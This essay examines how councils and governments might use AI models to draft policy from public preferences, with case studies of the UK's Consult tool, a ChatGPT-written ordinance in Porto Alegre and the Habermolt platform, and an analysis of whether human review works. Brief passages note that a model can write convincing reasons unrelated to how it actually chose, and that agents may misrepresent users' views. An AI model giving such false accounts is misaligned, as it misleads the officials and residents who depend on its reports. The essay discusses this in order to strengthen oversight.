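A system that combines preferences needs a list of the people whose preferences count and a rule for combining them. It can't derive the list or the rule from preferences alone, because that would already require a list and a rule.

Suppose 30 drivers from nearby villages regularly use the centre of the 55/45 town and want no change. If their preferences count, no change beats the ban by 75 to 55. The town could hold a vote on whether to include them. Assume everyone votes for the answer that leads to their favourite policy. If only residents vote, the 55 who want the ban keep the drivers out. If the drivers vote too, the 75 who don't want it let them in. Either electorate would vote to keep its own membership, a difficulty that democratic theorists call the boundary problem.

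The same thing happens with rules. In the original town, majority rule selects the ban and the egalitarian rule selects the peak-hour limits. Suppose residents judge each rule by the policy it would give them. A majority vote between the two rules then selects majority rule, 55 to 45. Applying the egalitarian rule to the same choice selects the egalitarian rule, because the worst-off resident scores 4 under the limits and 0 under the ban. Someone would also have to choose any third rule used to decide between them.

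So the starting point has to come from outside the calculation. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to human institutions. Towns escape the regress by inheriting their boundaries and election law from earlier decisions that nobody now reopens. The regress also doesn't prove that a person must supply the starting point. A model could propose one, and the claim that people should have the final say on it needs a further argument, such as Slater's.

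If a plan wins under every rule and every list of voters that anyone seriously proposes, the council can adopt it without settling which rule or electorate to use, and a model could quickly run all those counts. Where the results differ, the council can reduce the influence of self-interest by choosing one rule for all its future plans, before anyone knows which side the rule will favour. If the council buys a drafting system and never discusses the rule, it has still made a choice, because it has accepted whatever rule the developer built in.

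### Predictions as evidence

Lim and Savulescu distinguish between using AI as a source of knowledge and using it as part of the decision procedure, which allows predicted preferences to inform a decision without being treated as votes. If a model predicts that most shopkeepers will oppose the Saturday closure, a council can treat this as evidence and go and ask them, change the hours or look for a better argument, whereas using the prediction as part of the procedure would mean adding the predicted objections to the count. Lim and Savulescu also separate predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predictions of preferences from inferences about values. This last distinction resembles the one between delegates and trustees.

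They think predictions can also help policymakers justify a proposal. This use needs the most care. A prediction that people would accept a plan may be a good reason to propose it, but it can't replace their acceptance, just as the assistant's correct guess about the desks isn't an order from the employer.

Even perfectly accurate information about what people want might not settle what to do. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* warns against a "tyranny of big data", in which policymakers treat facts about preferences as if they were facts about values. The paper gives public preferences an important role where philosophers reasonably disagree, provided people formed them after efforts to reduce bias and prejudice. Where many ethical perspectives agree, it holds that preferences shouldn't override that agreement, however widespread they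 are, though policymakers remain accountable to the public throughout. This limit on preferences protects minorities from popular prejudice, but it gives considerable power to whoever judges when philosophers agree strongly enough to overrule the public.

A model's predictions can also gradually turn from evidence into procedure. Landru, for example, began as an adviser. If a council has followed a model's predictions at every meeting for ten years, those predictions determine its policy in practice, though not in law. The council could make this change easier to see by recording at each vote what the prediction was, whether members followed it, and why.

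### How legislatures already delegate

Parliaments have long delegated decisions to government agencies, which may understand a subject such as air pollution far better than legislators do but may also come to pursue aims the legislators never intended. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that AI systems create the same problems of unequal knowledge and diverging aims, and that American administrative law has developed tools for managing them. Caputo writes about using AI to help regulate AI, but much of the comparison also applies to a council that uses AI to draft policy proposals.

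- Stated aims: Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and can't simply hand over its power. On questions of major importance, it must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating.
- Reasons: An agency must consider all the evidence on record and give its true reasons for a decision, not a plausible story made up afterwards. Judges can check this even when they can't judge the science.
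- Public comment: People whom a rule would affect can respond before the agency adopts it, and they often know local facts that the agency doesn't.
- Review: Courts can examine what the agency did. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them.

A council might apply these tools by deciding for itself whether to restrict cars at all, since that is the major question. It could then give a model a narrower task, such as choosing closure hours and bus times that reduce through traffic by a fifth without adding more than five minutes to anyone's journey to the pharmacy. The model would publish its reasons and respond to residents' comments, and a committee could send the timetable back. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system researches a safety threshold and proposes a figure, while an accountable person might still make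 the final decision on whether to accept it.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that elected bodies must never let others decide details, but it doesn't establish that a model can replace an agency. Agencies employ people who can testify under oath and lose their jobs, and Engin and colleagues would say that this is what makes the agencies' decisions legitimate. The duty to give true reasons is also hard to enforce, because a language model can write a convincing justification for almost any timetable, whether or not it describes how the model made its choice. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning might eventually reveal more than officials reveal about themselves. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and notes that American courts are reconsidering basic parts of this body of law.

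### What people say they want

Surveys differ widely on public support for AI in government, partly because their questions differ. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. Respondents had to compare AI with politicians, so some may have supported AI because they dislike politicians.

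The Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans what role AI should play in different parts of society. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed AI having a role in making decisions about how to govern the country, while 74% thought it should play a role in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime. "A role" could mean anything from summarising letters to passing laws, so the 60% may include people who would accept AI drafting proposals under a council's control.

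The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked more precise questions in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries. (The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, so the ninth probably dates from 2026.) These were some of the results:

| What participants chose or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
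| An AI should decide community matters on their behalf | 3.7% |
| A human should decide community matters on their behalf | 8.4% |
| An AI should help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| They would let an AI represent their arguments at a meeting | 26.6% |
| They would let an AI attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| AI should find common ground "whenever it might be useful" | 38.0% |
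| Common ground that an AI finds should be the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans | 65.8% |
| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |

Nearly three times as many people would let AI look for common ground as would base policy on what it found. This fits Slater's distinction between writing a policy and authorising it. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans live with the consequences, a reason close to that of Engin and colleagues. But only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, as elected representatives do. The low support for AI decisions may therefore partly reflect a dislike of being governed by anyone else.

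The participants were internet users recruited through a paid research platform, and 67% were under 35, so the figures don't describe the world's population. An earlier survey, *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, also found that people wanted a human to make the final decision when AI supports important decisions about them. Age and knowledge of AI made only small differences. The survey's questions concerned decisions about individuals, so people might feel differently about a traffic plan.

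These answers cannot show whether delegation is right, and opinions may change as people get used to AI. But they matter to the argument from authorisation, because a public that opposes handing its rules to a model has not authorised anyone to do so.

### Task by task

In the table, "strong" means that the argument would apply even to a model that made no mistakes, and that the best reply leaves most of it unrefuted.

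| Task | What a model can do | What must stay human, and according to whom | How strong the argument is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Group residents' concerns, suggest questions and point out missing options | Setting the official question, if Lazar and Manuali are right to keep models out of formal decisions | Moderate. Agenda power is real, but people can amend or reject a suggested question. |
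| Deciding who is included | Find groups that are missing and show how different electorates would change the result | The decision on who counts, according to the regress argument together with Slater's | Strong that the system can't settle it from preferences alone. Moderate that a person must. |
| Choosing the rule | Show what each rule would pick in past or invented cases | The choice of rule, for the same reasons | Strong that somebody must choose. Moderate that it must be a person. |
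| Drafting | Write, compare and revise proposals | Nothing, according to Slater, if an informed public ratifies the result. The Cosmos Institute would want citizens to keep practising self-government. | Weak, unless drafting by a model replaces work that citizens would have done. |
| Forecasting effects | Estimate costs, traffic and likely objections | The use made of the forecast. Lim and Savulescu want predictions to inform policymakers without replacing consultation. | Weak for keeping forecasting itself human. Accuracy matters more than who does it. |
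| Weighing values | Set out the trade-offs and test whether a position is consistent | Moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance, according to Engin and colleagues | Moderate. People have to answer for the judgment, but the boundary is vague and a model can inform it. |
| Ratifying | Explain the proposal and answer questions about it | Regular, informed approval by the public or its representatives, according to Slater | Strong for important decisions. It is unclear how often people must vote and in how much detail. |
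| Answering for results | Keep records and report what happened | Accountability, according to Engin and colleagues, who want a person whom others can punish or remove | Strong that a person must answer. Weaker that this person must have been present in every decision. |
| Revising | Monitor effects, find patterns across many decisions and propose changes | The power to reverse a policy, which Engin and colleagues want to preserve for future citizens too | Strong for the power to reverse. Weak for keeping routine adjustments human if the aims are clear and people can review them. |

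## How public bodies use these systems and whether human review works

Hardly any governments are known to have asked a model to write policy from people's preferences, so few have had to decide how much of that work to delegate. Governments mostly use AI for an earlier step, such as sorting consultation comments into themes. Officials then check the results, and their corrections are some of the best evidence of how carefully people review a model's work.

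### What governments use AI for

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine types of use. The counts come from a shorter brief based on it, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). Fifteen cases involve "sense-making", which means grouping and summarising what people wrote. Nine involve chatbots that guide people through a consultation, and eight involve translation. None of the other six types has more than four cases.

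None of the nine types covers drafting policy from preferences. The closest is software that guides live discussions and looks for common ground, but the report's example of a group statement comes from the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind tested in experiments and no government has adopted. Helsinki used AI for a decision much like the traffic dispute. In 2023, it closed three central streets to cars for the summer, and residents and business owners used an image generator to picture what the streets could become, but the software did not choose among the options.

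Most of the AI adoption the OECD found was ad hoc or in pilots, led by local governments. The OECD collected its cases through desk research and warns that they may not reflect AI use in general, so some governments may be using these systems to draft policy without appearing in the sample.

In 2024, residents of Cambridge, in England, answered a survey and left comments on a map about the design of the city's northern neighbourhoods. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the city went beyond summarising these comments and drafted five design principles from them, then asked residents for feedback. An AI tool called Insights helped to analyse the responses and generated a report, which cut the time needed by about half. The city decided the content of the principles.

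### Sorting comments with Consult

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team within the technology department, built a tool called Consult to sort them. A public record that the department, DSIT, published in May 2025 describes how Consult worked at the time, using GPT-4o:

1. It classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
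2. It reads the responses in batches and lists the topics they raise.
3. It merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. "Deliveries will be ruined" might become "access for deliveries".
4. It goes back through the responses, marks which topics each one mentions and gives a reason.

Officials can edit anything Consult produces, and they write the consultation report themselves.

The first live test of Consult used a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), four officials reviewed the themes Consult proposed and could suggest merging, splitting, adding or renaming them. An AI engineer then used Consult to make the changes.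 Six officials divided the responses among themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned to each one.

Human reviewers made no changes to the themes Consult assigned to 60% of the responses. In the rest, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. For one question, which the evaluators chose as an illustration, Consult found the most common theme in 318 responses and the next in 277. After the corrections, the first theme fell to 250 responses and the second rose to 329, making it the most common. Makinson and colleagues consider such shifts minor because the same themes stay near the top. But the corrections would change what a minister heard if the minister were told only the most common theme.

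The officials also found that the list of themes was incomplete. They marked nearly 800 responses as "other", the label for responses that no listed theme covered, while Consult used it only 47 times. Some of the 800 were mistakes or negative comments that fitted nowhere else, but others raised important new themes. Most of the missing themes were on a longer list that Consult had generated and then condensed. The officials liked the initial themes and thought the tool reduced reviewer bias, but they wanted more influence over the list and found the process for changing it slow and tiring.

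The Scottish Government then published revised proposals, which also drew on meetings and correspondence, and the consultation informed a bill. Consult therefore affected what officials learned about public opinion, but officials wrote the policy.

The Department for Work and Pensions ran a much larger test during a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the main phase, reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged and found something outside the list of themes in only 4.5% of responses. Consult performed equally well for people with and without a self-reported disability. The department wanted these results to help decide whether to use the tool on every response.

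The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult with much less checking. Its call for evidence drew more than 50,000 responses, according to the government's page *Independent Commission for Water*. National Technology's *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours is the total, that is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts could only have checked some of them. Staff also read the responses from stakeholders in detail.

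The headline overstates the AI's part in abolishing Ofwat, the water regulator. Consult sorted responses, and the commission used them along with other evidence to write its recommendations. The UK and Welsh governments were then due to respond and consult on their own proposals.

Demand for Consult now exceeds capacity. According to the government's page *Consult* (2026), departments can join a waiting list, and the government plans a full rollout across departments in 2027. English planning authorities are also trying AI to analyse consultations on local plans, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). The Department for Transport has its own tool for analysing consultations.

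### A law written from one instruction

Other officials have used models to write law without consulting anyone's stated preferences. In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked the chatbot for a law to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged, without telling the other councillors where it came from, and revealed its origin only after the ordinance had taken effect that November.

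The councillors had all the formal power they needed to amend the ordinance or vote it down, and the voters could remove them. But they didn't know that a model had written the ordinance, so they had no reason to look for the mistakes that models make. A human lawyer's draft on the same subject might have passed just as easily, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that they read this one carelessly.

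A draft written to an official's instructions is easier to review than one based on public preferences. In Porto Alegre, Rosário knew what the ordinance was meant to do and could compare the text with that aim. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, asks how anyone can debate the intent of a law whose first draft came from an opaque model. People could at least ask Rosário what he intended. If a model had instead drafted the ordinance from a thousand residents' comments, the councillors would also have needed to check whether it reflected those comments, which they couldn't have done by reading the ordinance alone.

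### Whether reviewers agree or defer

When a reviewer leaves Consult's answer unchanged, the answer may be right, or the reviewer may have accepted it without much thought. The time spent on the check isn't enough to tell which. Half of the checks in the benefits consultation took 19 seconds or less, but many of the responses were short. Those that took 20 to 30 seconds to check averaged 44 words, which most people can read in about 11 seconds, leaving some time to consider the themes. Reviewers also spent longer on responses where they made more changes, as they would if they were reading them.

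The rates of agreement are harder to interpret than they look. These are the shares of responses in which the themes matched exactly:

| Test | Consult and one person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier consultation, tested in 2024 | 62% | 62% to 73% |
| Scottish consultation | 60% | Not measured |
| Benefits consultation | 73% | 65% |

The Incubator for AI concludes from the last row that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But both reviewers in that comparison started from the themes Consult had ticked. If two editors correct the same draft separately, each edited version will usually be closer to the draft than to the other version, because the two versions differ by both editors' changes. If each reviewer independently left 73% of Consult's answers alone, both would leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time, and they would match on the rest only if they happened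 to make the same corrections. Consult could therefore agree with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

The 2024 test seems to have avoided this problem. Two policy advisers labelled responses, apparently without seeing Consult's answers, and a senior adviser decided which labels were correct. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. Consult was less accurate than people who worked independently, yet it agreed closely with people who began with its answers. Deference could explain the difference, but so could improvements to the tool, since the tests used different versions of it. The tests also used different topics and lists of themes.

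The water commission's agreement rates also aren't directly comparable. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but Consult had two chances to agree where the groups had one. An analyst who independently agreed with each group 59% of the time would match at least one of them 83% of the time.

A department could measure how much reviewers defer to Consult by giving some of them its answers and others the same responses with no boxes ticked. The difference in how closely the two groups' answers matched Consult's would show how far the ticks had influenced the first group. The department could also plant a few wrong answers and count how many the reviewers corrected. Without a test like this, it can't tell whether a rise in unchanged answers means that the tool has improved or that the reviewers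 have stopped checking. Testing matters more if reviewers check only a share of responses, which the Scottish officials were keen to do once they had more confidence in the tool.

Habermolt relies on people to review the work agents do in their names, but few do. Low and colleagues report that 91 users had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, and only 8 of them (about 9%) had ever revised one. Yet 18% of opinions had been revised, so a few users, or agents updating their own work, may account for many of the changes.

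Users might leave their opinions unchanged because they agree with them. The figures would be the same whether all 91 users checked and 8 found a mistake, or only 8 checked and all of them found one. The similar wording of many opinions makes widespread satisfaction less likely. The platform counts unreviewed opinions the same way as reviewed ones, so it can't treat a user's silence as evidence of approval.

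Correcting an agent also takes more work than it first appears. A correction usually reaches the agent's memory and affects what it writes next, but it doesn't change the opinions the agent has already submitted. If an agent has misrepresented a resident's view of bus lanes in 20 debates, the resident must find and fix each one. An agent that joins more debates saves its user more time, but its mistakes take longer to correct. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is, prompting them while they are already on the site, and storing memory in separate units so that users can trace each unit to the opinions it shaped.

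In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants had to write a critique before the session could continue, so nobody could approve a statement by ignoring it. People can still be careless when review is compulsory, but they are at least shown the text meant to represent their views.

### What the law requires

UK courts expect public bodies to follow four principles when they consult people. A body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, explain them well enough for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time for responses, and conscientiously take those responses into account. The principles come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014.

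The fourth principle doesn't obviously forbid using AI to sort responses. Ministers have long relied on officials' summaries instead of reading every response, so a legal challenge would probably depend on whether the summary left out something important. But the question isn't settled. In 2025, DSIT acknowledged "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while making sure that all responses are properly read and considered, and was working with government lawyers to address them.

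Using a drafting model could also conflict with the first principle. If a council had a model write a complete traffic plan before consulting anyone, residents might argue that the council had already decided. Several unfinished drafts would be easier to defend. American agencies have a similar duty to consider the substance of public comments. An agency that relied on a count of themes wouldn't meet that duty if the count left out an important argument.

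The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't name consultation tools in its list of high-risk uses. The list does include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, except tools whose output doesn't reach people directly. A program that sorts comments for officials would therefore probably be excluded, while a chatbot that argued for a draft before a local referendum might be covered. Developers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

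The Act also requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule sets no minimum for how thorough the review must be. A city could therefore publish an AI-drafted summary without the label by having an official look it over, even if the official changes nothing.

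### Designs that make review count

A reviewer who sees one finished draft can judge whether it seems reasonable but can't tell what the model left out. The Scottish officials noticed the missing themes while reading the responses themselves, and later realised that most of those themes had been on Consult's longer list. In the later benefits consultation, the policy team chose from the long list and could add, edit or remove themes. Reviewers then found far fewer responses that the resulting list didn't cover, although the two consultations differed in many other ways. For the traffic dispute, a council could ask for several alternative drafts, including one written by a person without the model, and publish the ones it discarded.

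Reviewers should also give reasons. Consult supplies a reason for each theme it assigns, which officials can check against the response. But a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer, so the reviewer's own reasons matter more. A councillor who has to explain in writing why she prefers the peak-hour limits to the car ban must at least compare them. Unlike a ticked box, her explanation also gives residents reasons they can dispute.

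Residents can tell more easily than officials when a model has misread their comments, but officials have done most of the reviewing so far. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, recommends showing participants how the system categorised their comments and letting them flag errors. For example, a resident who wrote about walking from the bus stop to the pharmacy could see that the system had filed her comment under "general access" and object.

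Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which transcribes and analyses small-group conversations while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge its interpretation together. Unlike a weekly email, this reaches people while they still remember what they said and have time to respond. However, it works only for those who attend, and some may be reluctant to correct the record in front of their neighbours.

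Checking a random sample of comments takes less work and gives a good estimate of how often the model mislabels common themes. But like a random sample of residents, it can miss rare objections, so officials would also need to search for unusual comments and let the people who wrote them complain. When the benefits evaluation compared rankings, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so that comparison could also miss rare objections.

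Reviewers also need time. Because AI can draft laws and mobilise support quickly, Altman proposes a compulsory cooling-off period, with structured public debate, between a citizens' initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. A council could likewise set a minimum period for amendments before it votes on AI-drafted plans. The period would need to grow with the number and length of the drafts, or the model could produce more text than anyone could read before the deadline.

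How much a right to reject a draft protects people depends on what happens when nobody uses it. On Habermolt, an opinion stands unless the user objects, so inaction counts as consent. A council could instead let a draft lapse unless a set number of residents, or a committee, approved it. With users as inactive as Habermolt's, this rule would block most AI-written opinions, including accurate ones. That would be a serious drawback for a platform meant to spare people effort, but a reasonable one to accept for a plan that closes a road.

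People also need a way to object. DSIT provides no appeals process for Consult because, it says, the tool makes no decisions. It leaves complaints to the department that runs the consultation. Consult has no formal power to make decisions, but the way a tool sorts comments can determine which ones a minister hears about. Bertelsmann Stiftung recommends that governments publish where they use algorithms, how these affect a consultation and how people can object. It cites the Dutch government's public register of algorithms as a good example.

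Weinberg argues that public bodies often lack the staff to assess these tools, and that they routinely waive their contractual rights to audit them or use those rights poorly. Weinberg also proposes independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views as well as human analysts do. Tools that fail would be banned from public deliberation. Officials could run the tests with planted comments before each large consultation. Testing would take up some of the time the tools save, but the OECD cites an estimate that Consult could save 75,000 hours of work a year if the government used it for every consultation.
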